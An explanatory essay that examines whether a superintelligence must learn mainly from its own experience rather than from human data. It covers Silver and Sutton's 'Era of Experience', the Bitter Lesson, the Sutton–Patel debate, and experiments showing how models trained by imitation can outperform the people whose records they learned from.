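# Must a superintelligence break free of the human perspective? Learning from human records and learning from experience

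## What is the human perspective in an AI system?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans, and humanity's collective efforts, across nearly all intellectual work. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's top Go players, is not a superintelligence because it can only play Go. As an illustration of the standard, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that a superintelligence should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. No existing system can do that across such a broad range of work.

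Today's strongest AI systems are language models, programs that read and write text, and they begin by learning to predict what people wrote. Researchers disagree about how capable a system that starts this way can become. David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system far more capable than people will have to learn mainly from its own experience, by acting in a world and observing what follows. Silver led DeepMind's work on game programs that taught themselves, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error. Other researchers think a model trained on human records can become more capable than the people who made those records.

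In this debate, the human perspective means everything that people put into a learning system through their data, judgements, concepts, language and choice of tasks. Seeing where it enters requires knowing roughly how these systems learn.

### How the systems learn

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. Engineers feed the model a very large body of mostly human writing, and it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A phone keyboard does the same on a much smaller scale when it suggests the next word of a message. Predicting well across textbooks, court judgments and chat logs requires grammar, many facts and a fair amount of reasoning, so training a model to predict text can produce a system that answers questions.

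Imitation learning is the wider category, in which a system is trained to reproduce what people did or wrote in a given situation. The learner copies a complete, successful example, like someone who learns to make an omelette by copying a cook's movements one by one and never tastes the result. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) write in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* that language models effectively learn by imitating patterns in human-generated data, so pretraining belongs in this category too. Some authors use the term more broadly. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), the "expert" can be another AI system or the learner's own past successes. This kind of imitation may add no new human input, so it is worth distinguishing from the imitation of people.

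Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to act in ways that earn more reward, a number that measures success. A child learns to ride a bicycle this way. Nobody can write down the right muscle movements, so the child wobbles, falls off and gradually learns which movements keep the bicycle upright. The learner's environment is whatever it acts on and observes, such as a game, a proof checker, a simulated world or a laboratory. The main difference from imitation is that the learner produces its own data as it goes.

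Learning from human ratings combines the two. It resembles the work of an assistant who drafts letters in pairs for an editor. The editor only picks the better draft, but after a few hundred picks the assistant has a good idea of the editor's taste and writes to suit it. For language models, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) breaks the method into two steps. First, annotators choose between two answers to the same question, and a second program, the reward model, fits a score to their choices. Then reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The fitting usually assumes a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that annotators prefer answer A to answer B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where r is the score. Under this model, annotators prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time.

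*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that learned preferences replace hand-written reward functions. This is useful because nobody has to write "helpful" or "polite" as a formula. The drawback is that the annotator judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement.

Most current systems go through several of these stages. Developers first pretrain the model, then train it further in rounds on examples and rewards, and then freeze and release it. According to Genewein and colleagues, over the last year the later training stages have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more.

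### Two objectives

Pretraining and reinforcement learning differ most clearly in the quantity each one optimises.

```
Pretraining:              minimise   −(1/N) Σ log p(next token | context)

Reinforcement learning:   maximise   E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]
```

In the upper line, p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens in the training text. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. In the lower line, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over many runs, and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

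The upper line pushes a system towards giving each continuation the probability it has in human writing, so truth matters only so far as people write it. Suppose that in some context 70% of writers repeat a popular myth and 30% give the correct fact. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 receives an average penalty of 0.61, while a model that assigns 0.1 to the myth and 0.9 to the fact receives 1.64. Training therefore favours the model that repeats the myth at the human rate. In a context that looks like a medical textbook the split will be different, and a good model learns that as well. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that when a model has generated the text itself, a low penalty shows that the model assigns the text a high probability but does not establish that the text is correct.

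The lower line pushes a system towards whatever brings reward. A chess move that no grandmaster would consider is better than a respectable one if it wins more often. No term in the expression refers to people, but they still influence the system through r, because someone has to decide what earns reward, and through the environment that produces it. When a language model answers a single question and gets a single mark, the sum has only one term. Much of the current training on mathematics and programming works this way.

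Developers often combine the two objectives. One widely used method, which Yang and colleagues write out, subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. A heavy penalty keeps the system close to the way it wrote after imitating people, but without one, training can change its writing in any way that increases the reward.

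### Where people come in

The human perspective has four routes into a system, and developers can close one while leaving the rest open.

The most obvious way the human perspective enters an AI system is through training data, such as pretraining text, worked solutions by experts and records of games between strong players. The system picks up both the knowledge and the errors in this data, but only what people wrote down.

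Human ratings express people's opinions of the system's own output. Those opinions can still be applied after people stop rating, because a reward model fitted to a few thousand of their choices can score millions of new answers according to the same preferences.

The human perspective also enters through the language and concepts in which the system reasons. Language models usually write out intermediate steps in words before they answer, and those words reflect human ways of dividing up the world. People took a very long time to work out a concept such as force, but Genewein and colleagues point out that a language model gets it ready-made from text. Programmers can also add human concepts by hand, as they did in older chess programs by setting the value of a queen at about nine pawns.

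Finally, people choose the tasks and environments. They decide that a system should play chess or repair software, write the rules, and define success. This source of human influence is the hardest to remove. Rafiee and Sutton, who are sympathetic to reinforcement learning, concede that although its agents gather their own data, someone else defines the reward function that sets their standard of success.

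AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, shows that the human perspective can enter a system by one route when others are closed or nearly closed. It learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games, so the data route was closed. No expert rated its moves, because the reward came from the result of the game. Nobody told it what a queen is worth, so the route through language and concepts was nearly closed too, although programmers chose how to represent the board and the moves. But people invented chess, including its rules and its definition of winning, and AlphaZero could not have chosen another task.

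A language model is a messier case. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems by automatically comparing the final answer with a known one, and on programming problems by running the code against tests. No person rated the answers to those problems, so the human perspective could not enter through ratings. It could still enter by the other three routes, because DeepSeek-R1 started from a model pretrained on human text, it reasons in human language, and its problems came with targets fixed in advance.

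Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels, from L0, where people supply an answer or a judgement for every training example, to L4, where the rewards, the tasks and the system's skills all develop together with little human involvement. They discuss DeepSeek-R1's method at L0, even though its reward comes from automatic checks, because each new problem still needs its own reference answer or test. Even at L4, in their account, people set the overall intent and the safety limits. The levels are not meant to measure how much human knowledge went into the tools and starting data, so a method at L4 can still begin from a model trained on large amounts of human writing.

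### What "break free" can mean

Breaking free of the human perspective can mean at least three things: performing better than people, forming concepts that people lack, or learning with no human data. People often treat evidence for one as evidence for another, so later sections examine each separately.

Performing better than people is the least demanding of the three, and it entails neither of the others. A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at multiplication, using arithmetic that people invented and programmed into it. The same can happen in research. The results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof, from OpenAI's systems, that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. Modern language models of the kind OpenAI builds begin with pretraining on human text, so the proof shows that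 systems with a human starting point can reach results that people had failed to reach. It does not show whether the proof needed any idea that mathematicians did not already have. Genewein and colleagues raise this doubt about current models in general, asking whether whatever is superhuman in them comes only from speed and memory.

Forming concepts that people lack is harder to pin down, because one needs a way to tell that a concept is there. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) offers a workable definition, in which a machine concept is a property whose value for any input is determined by some function of the machine. It might be as familiar as "the machine refuses to answer" or as foreign as some numbered idea in superhuman chess strategy. To test whether a person has grasped the concept, one shows them new examples, such as new board positions,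 and checks whether they can predict the property's value. By this definition, people lack a concept if they keep failing the test. Having such concepts does not guarantee strong performance, either. The paper's foreign examples also include the firing of a single numbered neuron, and a badly trained network will have many properties that nobody can predict and that are of no use.

"Learning with no human data" describes only the source of a system's knowledge. A program that starts from random settings and practises alone for ten minutes fits the description but plays terribly. A program that practises for much longer may rediscover what people already knew. Silver now has a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that aims to build a system that learns entirely without human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover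 all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. This is a statement of ambition from people with money in the company, but it shows that someone is taking the strongest version of the idea literally.

Silver and Sutton note that experience and human data are not exact opposites. A dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of what it experiences. A software agent that spent its days dealing with customers would be in the same position. It could start with no human examples and still pick up human habits, because its environment is full of people. Silver and Sutton accept this. They count the report of a person who ate a cake and found it tasty as part of the agent's experience, but they consider an expert's verdict on the recipe before anyone has baked it to be prejudgement. Their main proposal therefore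 does not require the learner to be isolated from people, a condition that self-play at a board game nearly meets but that an agent working in human society could not.

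## Why would superintelligence need experience of its own?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton give several reasons why a system that mainly imitates people will fall short of superintelligence. They make the case in running prose, but it is easier to check as a numbered list:

1. Useful human data is running out. In mathematics, programming and science, strong systems have already used most of the sources that could still improve them, or soon will.
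2. New discoveries are absent from existing data. No textbook contains a theorem that nobody has proved.
3. Human raters cannot reward a strategy if they fail to see its merits.
4. A system that learns from people inherits their habits of thought, and only contact with the world corrects those habits.

They conclude that most of a superintelligence's learning will have to come from experience.

### Are the premises true?

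Whether data is running out depends on the learner. As AI systems improve, more of the world's text becomes as useless to them as a multiplication table is to an accountant. Experience is different because a stronger learner gets into harder situations, which teach it more. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress from human data alone was already slowing. But developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, so a shortage of text is mainly a problem for systems that only imitate.

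The premise about discoveries is true by definition, but it doesn't show that every discovery requires new experience. A theorem can be missing from every textbook even though the textbooks contain everything needed to prove it. Someone who had only ever read atlases could work out the shortest route between two cities that no traveller had linked, but could not find an uncharted island. Sutton made a similar distinction in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that mathematics is more like computing the consequences of assumptions, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world behaves. The premise is therefore a good argument for experience in chemistry but a weaker one in number theory, where a computer and a reliable way to check proofs may be enough.

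Raters who only read an answer can misjudge how well it will work. Suppose an assistant writes two recipes for tomato sauce, one of them with anchovies. Seven out of ten people who read the recipes prefer the plain one, but seven out of ten who eat both sauces prefer the one with anchovies. A system that learns from the readers will drop the anchovies, and ratings from more readers will only reinforce that choice. Silver and Sutton say that relying on such judgements usually limits performance, but the limit is what raters can recognise, which is often well above what they can do. Many people who could never write a good joke can recognise one, and a mathematician can check a proof that she would never have found. So this limit doesn't support Silver and Sutton's stronger claim, elsewhere in the paper, that agents trained in this way cannot go beyond existing human knowledge.

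Silver and Sutton use the history of physics to illustrate how an agent could inherit human habits of thought. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through animism, the belief that objects have spirits. With training data from 1,000 years ago, it might have used God to explain the same problem, with data from 300 years ago, Newton's mechanics, and with data from 50 years ago, quantum mechanics. People got from one stage to the next by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton write that an agent that cannot do this will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

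In a simpler version of the argument, Silver told WIRED in April 2026 that a language model trained in a society where everyone believes the Earth is flat would retain that belief unless it could interact with the world. Patel makes a similar point on Sutton's behalf in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), arguing that a model trained on data from 1900 could not come up with relativity.

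These examples are persuasive about beliefs, but human records also contain observations. A flat-earth society might own logbooks describing ships that disappear hull first over the horizon, and astronomers' notes that the Earth's shadow on the Moon is always round. By 1900, physicists had published measurements of the speed of light that fitted badly with the accepted theory. A careful reader could notice the conflict from the records alone. Pretraining does not directly reward a model for noticing such conflicts, since it favours repeating a popular mistake as often as people do, but it may still give the model the skills to notice them when asked. Researchers can test this with models trained only on old text. If the records contain no observation that reveals the mistake, however, someone has to make new observations.

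### What kind of experience?

Silver and Sutton call for four changes. An agent would have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and activity for months and accept a worse week for a better year. The agent would also act and observe beyond exchanging text with a user, for example by running code, pointing a telescope or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory. Its rewards would come from the measured consequences of its actions, such as the user's resting heart rate. Finally, it could reason in ways that people do not.

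They think human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought, and suggest that a system could discover better ones, perhaps using symbols or continuous quantities. They also want agents to build a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen after each action. The health assistant could then compare the likely effects of suggesting a gym or a podcast before recommending either.

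The four premises support some of these changes better than others. Grounded rewards directly address the problem of raters misjudging a good strategy, and grounded actions let an agent correct inherited mistakes by testing them against the world. A long stream matters most when consequences arrive late. AlphaZero did without one and learned from separate games. The case for non-human reasoning rests partly on efficiency, which is separate from whether human beliefs are true. An agent could reason entirely in English and still test its conclusions in a laboratory, as many chemists do.

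Silver and Sutton also explain why the field turned to human data. Reinforcement learning had mastered backgammon, Go and StarCraft, which all have a simulator and a clear definition of winning, but it did not extend to open-ended problems in the real world. Models trained on human text could handle a huge variety of tasks, but they lost AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge for itself. Silver and Sutton want both breadth and discovery. They object to imitation "in isolation", and they describe today's technology as a good enough foundation to build on. In 2025, they argued that experience should come to dwarf human data, but that human data could still provide the start, as it did for AlphaProof.

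### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton had already made a related argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes their program. Because computing power keeps getting cheaper, the methods that can use more of it do best in the long run. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

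He gives examples from chess, Go and speech recognition. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Computer Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation.

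The speech example makes Sutton's 2019 essay awkward to use against language models. Sutton counts the later success of deep learning in speech recognition as another win for computation, and those systems learned from huge sets of recordings of people talking. In the essay, learning from data that people produced wins out over researchers writing their knowledge into a program by hand. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) takes a compatible view, reading the essay's lesson as a claim about algorithms and treating the choice of training environments as a separate matter.

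This helps explain why people who build language models like the essay so much. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days, says it has become almost a biblical text among them. He says they assumed their models were a fine example of the lesson, because the models improve as computing power grows, and were surprised to find the essay's author unconvinced.

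Sutton told Patel that whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson is an interesting question. They use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the mistake of relying on human knowledge. He also said that the lesson described one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70 years. By Sutton's own account, then, the lesson can suggest that starting from human data is a bad bet but cannot prove it.

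### The dispute over the starting point

In the interview, Patel suggested that a model could first learn from human text, then use that knowledge as a starting point for learning from experience. Sutton rejected this, arguing that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, so it makes sense only if something can show whether the guess is right. A chess player's hunch about a move counts as prior knowledge because the game has a winner. In Sutton's view, a language model has no goal in the world, so it has no standard that makes one reply right and another wrong. It predicts what a person would say and does not change when something unexpected happens.

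This is a fair description of pretraining, but it fits poorly with a model that then practises mathematics problems and is rewarded only for correct answers, because that model has both a goal and a way to check its answers. When Patel raised mathematics, Sutton agreed that a system could have the goal of finding a proof. He defended his broader claim by appealing to history. He said that human knowledge doesn't have to be a bad starting point, but in practice it always has been. He speculated that people become psychologically locked into the approach and then lose to those who use more scalable methods.

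*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, grants that a continually learning system might be a better approach to AI. But it accuses Sutton of essentialism, meaning that he rules out abilities in language models because he thinks they lack some property, even when people can point to models showing those abilities. Sutton, who has since cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually, does not dismiss language models completely. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

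Patel replied that pretraining data is like fossil fuel. It will run out, but no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. He credits the analogy to the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Patel expects that someone will eventually find a method that learns everything from scratch and beats every earlier system, but he doubts that the first superintelligence has to work that way.

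His practical point is that trial and error teaches very little until a trial works. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row. A learner that picks at random from ten options at each step will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. A model that has learned enough from reading to pick the right step 80% of the time will succeed about once in 87 attempts, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes. These numbers are invented, but Karpathy met the real problem at OpenAI. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he told Patel about an early project in which an agent tried to operate web pages with a mouse and keyboard. It hardly ever stumbled on a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models.

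Sutton's answer to rare rewards is temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns to predict its eventual success and reinforces actions that raise that prediction. If capturing a piece in chess raises the predicted chance of winning, the system can reinforce the capture before the game ends. This spreads credit for success back over earlier steps. The method doesn't help much when a program has never succeeded, because the program has no successes to learn the prediction from. Self-play at Go largely avoids this problem because one side wins every game.

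Sutton also appeals to animals. He told Patel that squirrels learn about the world without going to school, and that infants wave their hands without anyone showing them the right movements. Karpathy thinks this leaves out evolution. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, which it could hardly have learned by moving its muscles at random. Since nobody is going to rerun evolution, he regards pretraining as a crude but workable substitute. Patel objected to this comparison, even though it supports his own side. He argued that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so we seem to inherit a way of learning more than knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining gives a network both facts and general methods for solving problems.

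Sutton has a better argument about cost. Every child has to learn about the world afresh, but engineers can copy a digital system. If one system learned from scratch at enormous expense, every later system could start with what it had learned. Sutton told Patel that this saving would matter much more than anything gained by learning from people. Copying could make the first system's training affordable, but it would not help if that system never made any progress.

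### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build the stricter version of the idea, which uses no human data. This differs sharply from the 2025 paper, which proposed building on existing models. According to The Decoder, Silver describes the goal as a system that learns endlessly. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reports that the "anti-LLM" developer will use Google's computing infrastructure. The company's approach does not prove that Silver now considers human data useless. A small company may simply prefer to try the version of an idea that nobody else is trying, and its investors Huang and Lin call the bet "genuinely contrarian".

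The company has plenty of money to try this. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed round, at a valuation of $5 billion. By September, six people had joined Silver with the title of cofounder. Four of them had worked with him at DeepMind, and three of those four had worked on AlphaStar, the program that beat top human players at StarCraft II. One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, was also among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and he now runs reinforcement learning at the company. Kahn describes no trained system or experimental result, so the company is so far evidence that some very good researchers believe in the approach, not that it works.

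### Other routes to superintelligence

Researchers at DeepMind, Silver's former employer, take a broader view. Genewein and colleagues start from AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, and discuss four ways in which it could lead to superintelligence:

- Scaling: developers keep increasing computing power, model size and data.
- Paradigm shifts: researchers replace or extend today's methods. *Grounded Scaling* puts world models under this heading, so much of what Silver and Sutton propose would belong here.
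- Collectives: large numbers of AI agents work together and achieve more than any one of them could, as companies and universities do.
- Recursive improvement: AI systems improve the methods, data or design of their successors.

The last three routes could all begin with language models, and the first describes how developers already improve them. A later essay, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), refers to several routes taking shape at once. Genewein and colleagues also discuss bottlenecks on each route and stress how uncertain any forecast is. Opinion is divided elsewhere too. The Decoder notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect much more progress from language models.

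Silver and Sutton's argument still partly applies to these alternatives. Ten thousand cooperating agents that all believe the Earth is flat are no more likely than one to correct the mistake, unless some of them examine the evidence. A system that redesigns its successor needs some test of whether the successor is better, and if that test is the system's own opinion, a mistake they share will survive every round. Each alternative needs a source of correction, but none requires a learner that has never learned from human writing.

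### Does the conclusion follow?

The premises support the claim that a superintelligence needs feedback from something other than human opinion. Where the records lack an answer and raters would misjudge it, the system needs another way to tell good ideas from bad ones, which a proof checker or a set of laboratory scales could provide. But none of the premises implies that reading human text first makes a system unable to use this feedback. The history of physics that Silver and Sutton describe suggests that it doesn't, because the physicists who developed quantum mechanics had all studied Newton.

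AlphaGo is a direct counterexample to the strict claim that learning from human data keeps a system below superhuman level. As Patel points out, it started from human games and still became superhuman. AlphaZero started without human games and became better, which suggests that human data may eventually stop being worth having. Even this much weaker claim may not carry over to science or business, since Karpathy considers Go so simple and closed that he calls it a harder version of tic-tac-toe.

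The case for throwing human data away needs a further premise, that the data does harm which later experience cannot undo, or can undo only with more effort than starting afresh. Sutton's explanation of why human knowledge has always turned out badly does not support this premise, because it is about the psychology of researchers. A whole field could become too attached to language models even if the models remained able to learn from experience.

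The harm could more plausibly occur inside the model, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a system tries, and a system trained on human text will rarely try things that people would not. In the problem with 20 steps, suppose that one of the correct steps is so strange that the model takes it once in a million times. Its chance of success falls from one in 87 to about one in 70 million. That is still far better than picking at random, but a self-taught system would not keep picking at random. If it could learn from easier problems first, it might reach the hard one with good judgement and no bias against the strange step. This is the strongest argument for starting from scratch, and it depends on whether there is a suitable series of easier problems, such as self-play provides in Go.

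Karpathy takes the worry about harm seriously but would still use human data. He told Patel that language models rely too heavily on what they remember and do poorly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He suggests removing much of the remembered knowledge after training and keeping what he calls the cognitive core, the part of the network that solves problems. That core would still have developed from text that people supplied.

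## Can a model trained on human records go beyond them?

Suppose developers pretrain a model on human records and add no reinforcement learning. If the model copies people perfectly, then under fairly mild assumptions it provably can't be better than the best people it learned from. But this limit depends on how the model picks its answers, and a small change to that method is enough for the model to exceed it.

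### How a copy can beat the originals

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this on chess. From about a billion games on the website Lichess, they trained three language models, each only on games by players rated no higher than a set limit (1000, 1300 or 1500). The models were tiny by current standards, with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They learned by predicting the next character in the written record of a game, and were given no board, rules or player ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at three levels of difficulty, and lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move.

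The models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. The 1000 model was therefore about 450 points above the best players in its training data. A player with that lead should score about 93 points in 100 games.

The models managed this only at a low temperature. A language model does not choose a move directly. It gives every possible continuation a probability, and a separate step then picks one. The temperature, τ, sets how strongly that step favours the likeliest option:

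```
chance of picking a move  =  p(move)^(1/τ)  ÷  Σ p(each move)^(1/τ)
```

At τ = 1 the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model plays each move as often as people did. Suppose that in some position 50% of players castle, 30% push a pawn and 20% blunder away their queen. At τ = 0.5 the model castles 66% of the time and loses the queen 11% of the time. At τ = 0.1 it castles more than 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used values as low as 0.001, where the model practically always plays the most common move.

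They also prove that at a temperature of 1 the copy can never beat the best player. The proof assumes that all k players contribute equally to the data for every position. A perfect copy then behaves like someone who draws a player's name from a hat before each move, so its average reward R is simply the average of theirs:

```
R(copy)  =  (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k   ≤   the largest of R₁ … R_k
```

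At a low temperature, a model that imitates many players plays the move that gets the most votes among them, and this vote can be more accurate than any single player. Suppose three players face positions with one good move and one bad one, and each finds the good move 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such players, the figure is 83.7%. But if the three players always make mistakes in the same positions, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each player alone.

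Most of the improvement in the chess models came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning for the model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature raised that chance from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. This fits the way weak players lose. They play reasonable chess for a while and then blunder, but they blunder in different ways, so a blunder is rarely the most common move in a position.

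The third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players resemble one another more. They found that in positions that had come up more than 100 times in a million games, players' choices varied less as the rating limit rose. On this account, a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but 1500-rated players lack some of the ideas that 2000-rated players have, and their peers lack the same ones. That is plausible, but both of the successful models also stopped at about 1500. Perhaps a network of that size, playing without a board, gets no better whatever games it is trained on, and the data on players' choices do not rule this out.

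Zhang and colleagues describe their result as cleaning up errors. They say it gives no reason to think a model can find solutions that no human expert could find.

### What happens when everyone is wrong

Voting cannot correct the flat-earth society in Silver's example, because nearly everyone there makes the same mistake. It can even make the group less accurate than its members. If three people choose between two answers and each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and that figure falls towards zero as more people vote. If 70% of the writers a language model learned from repeat a myth, the model will repeat it almost every time at a low temperature.

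The spread of the wrong answers matters more than their number. If 30% of people know the date of a battle and the other 70% are split among twenty wrong dates, the right date is still the most common answer. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar case with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about an invented world of people, places and occupations. Each expert had 20% of the facts right, and the errors were random. A model trained on the writing of 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

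Where people share a misconception, a model can still do well if those who know better do most of the writing. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% of the time on the other's. On a test that covers both subjects equally, each scores 60%. Now suppose that the specialist wrote 80% of the text on each subject. A perfect copy is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, with no voting at all. The chess theorem does not forbid this, because it assumed that everyone contributes equally on everything. For a copy to beat two experts a and b in this way, Abreu and colleagues show that the following must hold:

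```
E[ (r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b) ]  >  0
```

Here r is how well each expert does on a question, g is the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert, and E is the average over the test. On average, the experts who know more about a question have to write more of the texts on it. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and the model still came close to perfect when there were enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects.

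Suppose most people in a society believe the Earth is flat, but a few astronomers know it is round and write most of the text about eclipses. A model trained on that society's writing will tend to give the astronomers' answer to a question about eclipses. But if someone asks it an ordinary question about the Earth's shape in everyday words, it will probably say that the Earth is flat.

Even if nobody in the society believes in a round Earth, its records might contain pieces of the answer, one in a ship's log and another in a treatise on geometry. Abreu and colleagues tested a very simple case of combining such pieces. One expert knows who employs a person, another knows which city the employer is in, and no expert knows which city the person works in. A model with a billion parameters learned the separate facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared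 with 20% for a baseline that relied on simple statistical associations. More varied phrasing in the training text raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, it answered more than 60% correctly.

This is some evidence that a model can combine knowledge across authors, but the researchers had made the task easy. They had trained the model on 80,000 combined questions whose two facts came from the same expert, and every test question specified which two links to follow. A scientist in the flat-earth society would have to notice for herself that the logbook and the treatise belong together. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery.

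So imitation doesn't limit a model to the level of the best individual. A model that has read lawyers, cryptographers and everyone else can outperform each of them across the full range of subjects and correct many of their slips. But in all of these experiments, people had already written down what the model needed to work out the right answer.

### Does predicting text take more than writing it?

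Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can demand more intelligence than writing it, so the word "imitation" makes the task sound easier than it is. Someone who writes "8051 = 83 × 97" may have started with the two primes and multiplied them. A model predicting what comes after "8051 =" has to find the factors. If it guesses evenly among the 25 primes below 100, its penalty under the pretraining formula is 3.2. If it can factorise, the penalty is close to zero.

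One of Yudkowsky's examples is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists only had to copy down their instrument readings, but a model has to predict them. Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI, has made a similar point with a detective novel. The author chose the murderer before writing the first chapter, but a reader has to solve the case to predict the name on the last page. In both tasks, a predictor already as clever as the author would still do better if it were more intelligent.

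This is a good argument about what the task requires, but it is weaker evidence of what models learn. Training pushes a network towards better predictions without guaranteeing that it will find them. Most of the available improvement comes from grammar, common facts and style, and the rare passages that require difficult reasoning hardly affect the average prediction error. Yudkowsky also mentions text that follows its own cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to compute from the text but extremely hard to reverse. A perfect predictor would have to reverse it, but no language model has learned to do so from examples.

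A model can also learn a lot from its data without finding the principle behind them. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would work out the law of gravity. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper article that draws on a feature in *Nature*, the model came up with a different incorrect law for each system instead of the single law that covers them all.

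A model also won't necessarily write what it could infer, and getting better at prediction would not change that. If asked to continue an essay by an average physicist of 1890, a perfect predictor would write as that physicist would. It would refer to the ether, the medium that people thought light travelled through, even if it had somehow inferred that the ether does not exist.

In a 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested that a model asked how a person of exceptional insight would respond might be able to extrapolate to such a person, even if nobody like that exists. He may be right, but pretraining has no text by that person to compare the extrapolation with, and most writing about imaginary geniuses is by authors who were not geniuses themselves.

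In the flat-earth society, the prediction argument works only for some records. Ships' logs give the height of the Sun at noon in different ports, and a model that had learned the shape of the Earth could predict those numbers better. Sermons about the edge of the world contain only opinions, so a model can predict them by learning those opinions. A very good model might use a round Earth to predict the logs and still describe the Earth as flat in conversation.

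### Models that have read nothing recent

A vintage language model is trained only on text from before a chosen date, so researchers can test whether it arrives at ideas that people had later. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version, now called the Einstein test, at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

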